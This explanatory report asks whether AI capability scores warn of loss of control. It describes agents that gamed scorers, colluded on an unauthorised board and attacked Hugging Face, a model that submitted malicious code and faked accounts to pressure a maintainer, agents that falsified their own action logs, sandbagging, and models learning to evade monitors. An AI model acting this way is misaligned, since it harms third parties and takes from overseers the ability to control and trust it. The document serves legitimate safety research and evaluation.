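Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, can earn reward on any kind of task, while a habit that suits one kind earns reward only there. Suppose a company runs a million training attempts, divided evenly among ten kinds of task. Training can then reinforce a habit specific to one kind at most 100,000 times. With a thousand kinds of task, that limit falls to 1,000, but reward-seeking can still earn reward in all million attempts.

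*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a deliberately simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can be very rare at the start of training and still dominate at the end, provided the tasks are diverse enough.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 3 December 2026) tries to make such arguments more rigorous. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction covers only the direction of change, so it can't be used to estimate how much any particular commercial model seeks reward.

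Developers who want agents to handle unfamiliar work have good reason to vary the training. If the prediction is right, the choices that raise scores on many kinds of task may also encourage reward-seeking, so a rising time horizon would be weak statistical evidence of reward-seeking. The developer's training records would be much better evidence, because two models can reach the same score through different training.

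Training can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that some improvements in behaviour carried over to areas outside the training and persisted despite attempts to undermine them. Whether training makes a model behave better or worse therefore depends on what the training rewards, and either kind of training could produce a high capability score.

The ingenuity of a model's cheating is more closely related to its ability. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved. They also warn that if developers penalise the hacks that a monitor detects, the model may learn others that the monitor misses. Detected cheating could then fall because the model hides it better.

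### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data to prove it succeeded. According to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the company had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking to see the models' full abilities.

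The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

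OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way. Many of these agents looked for a way to cheat, and some discovered that other agents were running at the same time. On 8 July, one started an unauthorised message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and roughly 1,200 had used it by 13 July.

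The agents used the board to organise a joint search for a cheat that would work on every agent's task. One agent coordinated the search and sent out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided further. The search led some agents to look for a way into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and data. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack, and roughly 60% of the board's messages and files related to it.

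Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Journalists had at first assumed that they were trying to steal the benchmark's answers. The agents attacked a real company because they believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built any such check. This closely resembles what Højmark and colleagues measured, since the agents' behaviour depended on what they believed about the scorer, whether or not it was true.

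The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in anyway. They expected the shared research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

The attack faded on 12 July. Many runs had ended by then, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The intrusion had also produced little of use against the scorer. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs stopped at the same time. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. As of 22 July, it had found no sign that they had altered its public models, but it was still checking for effects on customers' data.

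The investigation has some important weaknesses. The investigators had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the records evaluated, an agent had falsified some of its own recorded actions, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that, apart from the removals they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that this affected some decisions about the draft.

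### What people had foreseen

Several kinds of evidence were available before the attack, at least to somebody:

| Evidence | What it gave reason to expect |
|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Agents able to complete longer technical tasks |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Agents going too far to finish hard tasks, and rogue deployments becoming more robust within months |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Frequent cheating by one of the models that later took part |
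| OpenAI's own models during training | Agents sharing ways to cheat |

The time horizons were relevant to whether agents could carry out an attack lasting several days, but they gave no reason to expect such an attack during a test or to expect agents to cooperate.

METR's June evaluation came closer to predicting behavior. Højmark and colleagues report that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. The model sometimes used its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. A few weeks later, agents running the same model again tried to learn how a hidden scorer worked, this time with hundreds of other agents and in a way that harmed another company. METR had identified the tendency in this model, but had not seen it at that scale or directed at that target.

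In May, METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust. It was right about the general direction, but the July attack fits that prediction only partly. OpenAI had started all the agents itself, but it had not authorised their cooperation or their choice of target. The attack also ended soon after many of the agents' runs did, so it is a weak test of whether agents could have kept going against a determined effort to stop them.

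The most specific warning came from inside OpenAI. OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a critical account of the incident, states that OpenAI's models had already created a message board during training, where they exchanged ways to hack and cheat. They weren't taking a cybersecurity test, so the nature of the test can't explain their behaviour. OpenAI described these earlier incidents after the attack, in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the incidents or confirm OpenAI's description of them.

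Cotra had sharply raised her forecasts of agents' abilities in March, yet she titled her August post on the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise suggests that the capability trend did not make this kind of event look imminent, even to someone who took the trend seriously. OpenAI's staff were much better placed to expect it if they knew about the earlier message board.

So records of what models had already done were a better guide to their behavior than capability scores. But none of these warnings was a forecast of a specific event by a set date. Models cheat on tests fairly often, and few of those cases lead to an attack on a real company. Without a count of the false alarms, a high cheating rate is a poor basis for predicting a particular incident, though it is a reason to investigate a model more closely and contain it better.

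### What tests of single agents missed

Most of the scores discussed so far describe one agent working alone. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents on the message board reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the others, and an agent working alone gets no such help.

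AISI's later results with GPT-5.6 Sol show that a single-agent score can be misleading. Working alone, the model never got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Yet agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had helped break into Hugging Face in July. The comparison isn't exact, because Hugging Face's defences may have been easier to breach and a stronger model was also involved. Still, the model's failure on a hard simulated network did not mean it couldn't take part in a serious intrusion.

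Being in a group can also change how willing agents are to misbehave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), by Sumer Vaid, reports 17 experiments on this with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

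An evaluator who tested such agents one at a time would have found them mostly honest, which was true of agents working alone but did not predict what they did in a team. Their behavior in a team also undermines the earlier calculation for 30,000 agents, which treated each run as independent. If most agents copy a cheat when they see one, the total amount of cheating depends more on how many agents can see the first cheat than on how rare that first cheat is.

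Cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a company, and Vaid's experiments don't show that agents would copy an attack as readily. The fact that 90% of active agents joined in July is limited evidence that they would, because those agents were already using a board devoted largely to cheating. They had started looking for a way around the rules, or had at least found others who were. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them ever used the board.

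Companies increasingly run agents in large teams, so a rate measured on single agents will become less useful. Testing groups is harder, since the result may depend on how many agents there are, what they can see of one another's work and whether one of them directs the others.

### An incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In the same month, another developer's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by AISI and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

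AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. Telling it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model could make the right moral judgement without acting on it, so a high score on tests of ethical judgement does not guarantee good behaviour during a task.

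Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also more often wrote that they were being tested. A real improvement in behaviour would be evidence against any fixed link between newer, stronger models and worse conduct. But if they attacked less only because they detected the test, the lower rate is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. The replays alone can't show which explanation is right.

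### A warning, or a goal pursued too hard?

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the company's AI had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. In his view, the system was given a goal and found a way to cheat.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, disagreed in the same article. He accepted that "rogue" would be the wrong word if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. But he thought the word fit behaviour so far from what the developer intended. OpenAI had asked for a solution to a task, and breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to provide one.

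The METR and Redwood investigation, published five weeks after Woodward spoke, partly supports him. The agents were trying to pass their tests, and they attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer. Activity dropped when the attack stopped helping and many runs ended. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had found much the same goal in the spring, before either July incident. Agents overreached to finish hard tasks, but METR did not know of any that sought lasting power.

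Other findings fit his account less well. Some agents put their own results at risk to help others, which an agent that wanted only to pass its own test would not normally do. Many of these volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway and so thought they had little to lose, which partly explains their choice. But the investigators also found a general willingness to help other agents, a goal nobody at OpenAI had assigned. The agents also knew that the attack was outside their instructions, so it is hard to describe as a simple misunderstanding of the task.

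Some observers consider OpenAI's hacking incident a warning of something much worse. *Fortune* ran the headline *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), and an OpenAI spokesperson told the magazine that the incident marked "an important moment for AI safety" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The economist Joshua Gans had long argued that society should wait for evidence of serious harm before slowing AI down. In *It's worse* (2026), he writes that the investigation's findings are the kind of evidence he was waiting for.

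Whether the attack counts as a loss of control depends on which of the definitions given at the beginning one uses. It meets the lower threshold of Uuk and colleagues, because OpenAI failed to predict or steer its agents for several days. It falls far short of the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The fifth step of the early-warning argument requires even less than Uuk and colleagues do, and the events of July are good evidence for it.

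A lasting escape requires more than that. An agent that cares only about passing a test has little reason to keep running once the test is over, and no reason to hide on a server for months. People who attribute July's events to excessive zeal can therefore accept all of the investigation's findings and still think an attempt to take lasting power is unlikely.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how an agent with "fitness-seeking" motives, such as pursuing reward or continued deployment, might take on a more ambitious aim during a long piece of work. Perhaps somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task, or there was no longer any reward to pursue. The agent could then pass the aim on to other agents through shared memory or messages, so the aim might need to arise only once.

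Evidence now supports part of this mechanism. On the message board and in Vaid's experiments, agents quickly picked up forbidden behaviour from one another. The other part, a change from wanting a good score to wanting lasting power, remains a hypothesis. A longer time horizon would give this change more time to happen within a single task, and would make an agent more dangerous if the change happened. But it wouldn't show that the change was more likely at each step. Researchers could learn that only by watching agents over long periods, including when they work together.

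## Does a low score show that a system is safe?

Nobody has yet watched agents for long enough to know what they will attempt over weeks of work. Developers and evaluators have therefore often justified releasing a model by arguing that it lacks the skill to do serious harm, whatever it attempts. This reverses the early-warning argument by treating failure on short tasks as evidence that the danger is absent.

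A low score can be evidence that an agent is safe even if a high score isn't evidence that it's dangerous. If escaping human control is much harder than any task in a test, an agent that passes may still be unable to escape, but an agent that fails almost certainly can't. OpenAI reasoned this way in 2026 when it placed its GPT-5.6 models below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, in its tests, they couldn't attack hardened targets from start to finish on their own.

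### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR used the argument in its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, which OpenAI summarised in the model's system card. Over three weeks, METR considered whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, replicate itself without permission, or seriously mislead researchers about its abilities and sabotage their work. It tentatively concluded that all three were unlikely.

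METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% interval 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. This was in line with the long-term trend. METR then checked whether the model's failures were real and found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved. It was confident that these failures were due to the model's limitations and not to faults in the tasks.

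The model might still have had abilities that the test didn't reveal. METR reviewed 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI assured METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities and knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance. METR judged the measured ability to be far below what each danger would require. It added that its conclusions would probably hold even after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

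This margin was small, so even a correct judgement about GPT-5 would soon have needed renewing. Going from 90 minutes to 135 is 0.58 of a doubling, which takes about four months at the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, or 11 weeks at the 131-day rate that METR later calculated.

The comparison with the dangers is the hardest step to check, since no experiment has established how long a horizon an agent needs to escape. In a November 2025 report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that a tenfold speed-up would require agents to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, because in some areas reviewing and correcting their code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. Rogue replication would require them to work reliably while police or fraud investigators looked for them. METR thought agents were far from either, because they usually did worse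 in real settings than on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems also made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

In the same report, METR replaced its earlier margin with a forecast. It estimated the growth rate and current horizon many times from resampled data, projected each estimate forward, and took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models in April 2026. METR considered any horizon below 20 hours too short for a catastrophe by either route, but warned that a breakthrough could disrupt the trend.

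Three months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. This doesn't refute the forecast, which covered only OpenAI's models and METR's older tasks, but the gap between 12 and 20 hours was much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. By June, the tasks were nearly saturated, and METR (2026) got estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. It had to base its judgement of low risk on other benchmarks and the general trend. Evidence from outside the tests had also become less reassuring, since METR's second trial suggested that AI now sped up experienced developers.

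### What a run of failures can prove

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all 100 of its attempts at a task, its true success rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, it would succeed about 300 times in 10,000 attempts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a company can't ignore rates this low.

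| Runs, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Many published failures come from the top half of this table, including those from METR's usual six runs per task and Claude Opus 4.7's four attempts to make money. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent, one of its earlier systems, failed a simulated hacking exercise in all 16 runs, then solved it once when it was run 30 times. If its true success rate was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 original runs.

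Evaluators also learn little about other tasks by repeating the same one. An agent that fails one exercise a hundred times may be missing a single piece of knowledge that a slightly different exercise doesn't require. AISI has developed a statistical method, HiBayES, that groups runs by task and tasks by wider domain, so that analysts can estimate the uncertainty at each level. According to AISI, conventional analysis can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

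### Google DeepMind's milestones

Direct testing is impractical when success is very rare. If an agent completes a task once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 10,000 full runs to see one success. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such a task into milestones. They started the agent at the beginning of each milestone, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates. If an agent succeeds at each of four milestones 10% of the time, its estimated success rate on the whole task is one in 10,000, and a few hundred short runs are enough to estimate the four rates.

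On one task, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From these 40 failures per model, the DeepMind team calculated that each model's chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700, with 97.5% probability. Testing the whole task directly would have required about 10,000 failed runs to support the same limit.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. The method worked well on nine tasks when they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When they counted only the final answer, its estimates were too low, and on seven tasks the true success rate lay outside the 97.5% interval.

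The agents had found other routes to the answer. A programmer can often fix the bugs in a large program in several orders, and milestones that prescribe one order leave out the rest. In a safety test, this error makes an agent look less capable than it is, and an agent that wanted to escape would have no reason to follow the evaluators' route.

When an agent couldn't pass a milestone, the DeepMind team had an expert choose among several next actions that the model proposed, and converted the amount of help into a probability of success. Højmark and colleagues found that this method understated success even more. It gave each step at most a 50% chance of success, even if the model's first proposal was right. Ten trivial steps would therefore give an estimated success rate of at most 1 in 1,024.

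A low probability per run can also add up if the agent keeps trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 40 Gemini failures to see how many attempts would keep the risk of completing the task below 1%. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent kept the milestones it had passed.

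The difference is so large because an agent that has to start again after every failure needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps its progress needs any four. Suppose the chance of passing each milestone is 8.8%, the highest equal rate that 40 failures allow at 97.5% confidence. The chance of finishing within 30 attempts is then below 0.2% for the agent that starts again and about 27% for the agent that keeps its progress. Intruders often keep what they have gained. For example, a stolen password still works after the next step fails, unless the failure alerts someone who changes it.

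Even the stricter limit depends on assumptions that the tests didn't check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or take another route, and that it does no better from situations it reaches by itself than from the prepared starting points. Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that there is only one route.

### Bringing out a model's best performance

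A failure is evidence of inability only if the evaluators gave the model a fair chance. In OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises, the main GPT-5 model solved none without hints, while a smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved one in two of 30 runs. OpenAI thought this was probably because the main model typically made shorter attempts. The two successes could also be luck, but the smaller model also did better than the main one when both had hints, and it then solved an exercise that no earlier model had solved.

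The scaffold can make an even larger difference. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but below an hour with OpenAI's Codex, although METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks for both. To check whether a cap on text was limiting the model's performance, METR allowed 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt and saw only modest gains after the first 5 million.

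When METR left out seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. When it also counted cheating as success, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR could accept an error of this size because it thought even a system with a 20-hour horizon would be too weak to pose either danger. If the measured ability had been close to the dangerous level, the same error would have made the conclusion unreliable.

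Evaluators can't try every improvement that somebody might make after a release. METR (2024) proposed that they make a basic effort to improve the agent, then examine its remaining failures and judge which would be easy to fix. If an agent fails because its scaffold cuts off long error messages, a user could fix that in an afternoon. If it can't understand the messages, it may need a better model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for agents that had received little or extensive improvement of this kind.

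A model's answers to questions asked without a scaffold are even weaker evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about an imagined situation may not match what an agent built on it would do, because the agent receives far more information and can act on it. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately perform below its ability.

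### How a steady gain can look sudden

Even an accurate low score can soon be out of date. Højmark and colleagues point out that a slight fall in an agent's error rate can dramatically increase its success on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task has 500 steps and any mistake causes failure. At 99% reliability per step, the agent succeeds about 0.7% of the time (0.99⁵⁰⁰). At 99.9%, it succeeds 61% of the time.

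At the current pace, such an improvement might take about a year. On Ord's model of a constant failure rate, the error rate halves whenever the time horizon doubles, which now happens about every 3.6 months:

| Months from now | Reliability per step | Success on the whole task | Chance that 20 test runs all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.7% | 88% |
| 3.6 | 99.5% | 8% | 18% |
| 7.2 | 99.75% | 29% | 0.1% |
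| 12 | 99.9% | 61% | Almost zero |

An evaluator who ran 20 attempts today would probably see only failures, and one who repeated the test a year later would expect about 12 successes, even though the agent's improvement had been steady. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, and steps differ in difficulty, so the actual success rate could rise more slowly or more quickly. Evaluators would get an earlier warning if they recorded how far each run got, as AISI does on its simulated networks.

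The apparent size of the jump between two recent OpenAI models depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed AISI's Zero Energy attack, while GPT-6 Astra completed it every time. On CyScenarioBench, where models also have to carry an attack through from start to finish, Irregular found that average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The Zero Energy results alone would have given no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was already succeeding at other attacks about a quarter of the time.

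### Models that are not yet public

A company may be using a stronger model internally while outsiders test the one it is about to release. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it noted that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed. Thieves can steal a model's weights before release, and agents can cause harm inside the company. METR therefore concluded that evaluators should assess such risks before or during training and leave a margin for further progress.

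In its November 2025 forecast, METR assumed that OpenAI might have had a model as capable as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 60 days before that model's release. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 60-day lead means that a company's internal models have horizons about 1.5 times as long as those of its public models. With a six-month lead, their horizons are 3.2 times as long, and a low score for the public model is much weaker evidence about the systems with the most access to the company's computers.

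METR's approach has since changed. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* focuses on developers' internal agents. METR proposes to examine incidents inside the company, whether training may have concealed signs of worse misalignment, whether agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the growth of capabilities. The case for safety then depends less on what agents can't do and more on what they have done and whether anyone would notice if they did serious harm. Outsiders can't collect this evidence from a public model, so METR needs the developer's cooperation.

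### When failure is good evidence

A low score is good evidence of safety if the task is easier than the dangerous act, the act requires the ability that the task measures, and the evaluators have tried hard to get the model's best performance. An agent that can't keep a program running for a week on a server it has permission to use won't keep one running on a server whose owner is trying to remove it. The failure of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to solve Irregular's "Elite" challenges is much less reassuring, because attackers can do great damage through easier flaws. Most of the intrusions that worried British officials this autumn used known weaknesses.

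Evaluators have long tried to choose tasks that measure abilities an AI would need to be dangerous. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), METR meant the 86 tasks it used for that model to test prerequisites for dangers such as self-replication and faster AI research. But it is hard to be sure that an ability is necessary. An agent inside a company doesn't have to copy its weights to start a rogue deployment, and an agent that can't complete an attack alone may get help from others, as agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did in the attack on Hugging Face.

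METR's evaluation of GPT-5 met these conditions fairly well. Its tasks were shorter than a real escape and involved no opponents, both main dangers required software skills, and METR looked for several ways it might have underestimated the model. Its conclusion was reasonable for a few months. The same argument is much harder to make for the models of December 2026, because they complete most of the tasks GPT-5 failed.

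A low score on strategic judgement may now be better evidence of safety, because in early 2026 Anthropic's best internal models could barely recognise a good plan for evading oversight. Inventing such a plan is usually harder than recognising one, and agents would probably need to do both to stay hidden from a determined search. But METR's test of this was small, and the models it tested are now at least eight months old.

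## What findings would show whether the scores are a warning?

METR's test of strategic judgement had only 32 items. A larger version, repeated on each new model, could do a lot to show whether rising scores are a warning. So far, people on both sides have mostly interpreted results after seeing them. Some take a rising time horizon to mean that danger is getting closer, while others take it to mean that programming tools are improving. To find out who is right, researchers need tests for which the two sides predict different results, and both sides have to make their predictions in advance.

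### Predictions that can fail

| Test | Expected if the scores are a warning | Expected if they say little about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Predict results on long tasks from short ones | Predictions hold for much longer tasks, including open-ended ones | Predictions fail, and by more as tasks get longer |
| Track stealth and strategic judgement | Both rise along with ordinary scores | They rise only if training targets them, or not at all |
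| Compare incidents across model generations | Severity rises with scores, after allowing for use and reporting | Severity depends on access, safeguards and training |
| Score forecasts of risk | Forecasters do better when they know the scores | Knowing the scores makes little difference |
| Repeat assessments inside companies | Agents become better at sustaining a rogue deployment as scores rise | That ability stays flat, or changes with the safeguards |

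A further rise in coding scores isn't on the list because both sides expect one. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who think institutions will slow AI's effects on society, also expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Another year without a catastrophe wouldn't do much to settle the question either, because many people who take the warning seriously think a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year.

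Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a finding should change someone's belief:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the finding if the scores are a warning ÷ its probability if they aren't)

These invented numbers illustrate the rule. Someone thinks the early-warning and sceptical readings are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A test then gives a result that had a probability of 0.7 on the early-warning reading and 0.3 on the sceptical one. The odds become 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, which puts the probability of the early-warning reading at 70%. A person who started at 20% would end at 37%. A further rise in coding scores might have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9 on the two readings, which would move an undecided person from 50% to only 51%.

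Three independent results with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would raise that person's estimate from 50% to 93%. But the five tests would often involve the same few models from the same few companies, so their results wouldn't be fully independent.

### Predicting long tasks from short ones

Researchers could run the first test without special access to companies. They would fit an agent's success curve using only tasks shorter than, say, four hours, and publish the success rates the curve predicts for longer tasks before running the agent on them.

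Suppose an agent's results on short tasks imply a 50% horizon of 27 hours. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, the agent should complete about 17% of one-month tasks, or roughly five out of 30. If that prediction is right, there is only a 3% chance that the agent will complete one or none of the 30. But under Ord's constant failure rate, the same horizon gives a success rate of 1.4%, and one or no successes would be normal. Researchers therefore have to choose the curve before they see the results, because afterward they could probably find one that fits.

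Nguyen and Fithian did something similar when they predicted results on task families they had left out of the fit. However, they didn't divide the families by length, so the remaining families would normally include tasks about as long as the ones they were predicting. Researchers could make a first attempt at the harder test with METR's existing data, by fitting the curve to tasks under an hour and predicting results on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The attempt would be rough because people have timed only five of those 31.

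In some kinds of work, the test may fail at the start because the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether agents can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that this time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for such work would mean little, even if it grew quickly.

The long tasks should include open-ended ones, graded by experts who don't know whether a person or an agent did the work. Success on checkable tasks would surprise few sceptics, since agents have already recreated large programs. If agents succeeded less often on open-ended tasks than the curve predicts, the scores could still be an early warning, provided the shortfall amounted to a steady delay, as it seems to on OpenAI's internal tasks. A shortfall that grew with task length would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics.

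Writing enough long tasks will be difficult. Nguyen and Fithian doubt that METR can easily extend its suite to tasks longer than 30 hours, and Kinniment and colleagues call capabilities "harder to measure" in the title of their November update.

### Tracking stealth and strategic judgement

For the second test, evaluators would give every new model the same problems in strategy and concealment and compare the results with the model's ordinary scores. They would need far more problems than METR had. For a model that is guessing, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points with 32 problems and about five with 400, which is small enough to distinguish guessing from being right 60% of the time.

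There is already some evidence on stealth. In experiments that METR described in late 2025, a model worked on a software task and secretly tried to complete another while a second model monitored it. Models with longer time horizons were better at evading the monitor, as we would expect if the scores are a warning. They were also better monitors, so a company that upgrades its agents and monitors together might be no worse off. In a related experiment with science problems, models nearly always wrote down their plan for evading the monitor in their reasoning, where a monitor with access could read it, so a serious investigation would probably catch an agent that does this.

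People who expect stealth to keep rising with coding skill often assume that both depend on a common ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions accounted for most of the differences in their benchmark scores. Results on simpler benchmarks could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

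The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces a model's results to a single number and places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI says the index now draws on 41 benchmarks. A benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model should score halfway between the lowest and highest realistic scores. The lowest isn't always zero, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), since guessing gives a score of 25% on four-option questions, and errors in a benchmark can keep the highest below 100%. Because many models have taken several benchmarks, Epoch can use these overlaps to link old, easy benchmarks with new, hard ones.

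Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one number per model predicts its individual benchmark scores very well. It would predict them badly if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. Epoch also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. That sum accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

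A second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which explains the title. Epoch could not distinguish the remaining components from noise. But the first component explained only half the variation, and Epoch had to fill in missing scores using the results of similar models, which may have made the abilities look more closely related than they are.

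Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in one field is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in another, which gives some reason to expect that models that are better at coding are also better at stealth.

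The passage of time can inflate such correlations. Children's shoe sizes, for example, correlate with their vocabularies only because both grow with age. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in benchmarks that cover many years with few data points, including METR's time horizons, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. To test stealth fairly, evaluators should compare models released within a few months of one another.

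Even a strong correlation among today's models may not hold if developers change how they train them. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores on different tasks correlate. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a model that gets better at software should also get better at hiding. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on many abilities at once. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, though Epoch considers the pattern in Claude's scores slight evidence for the contingent one.

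If agents' skills depend on what companies train them to do, stealth might lag far behind coding, since companies have little reason to teach agents to hide from them. But they could teach it by accident. METR reports that a small model learned to fool a much larger monitor, based on GPT-4o, after researchers trained it directly against that monitor. A company could teach its agents the same skill by penalising them whenever a monitor catches them. Stealth might then rise sharply while coding scores barely changed, and the time horizon would give no warning.

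An experiment would provide stronger evidence than any correlation. A developer could train some copies of a model further on software and others on unrelated work, testing every copy for stealth before and after. If only the software training improved stealth, a causal link as well as a trend would support the early-warning reading.

### Comparing incidents across generations

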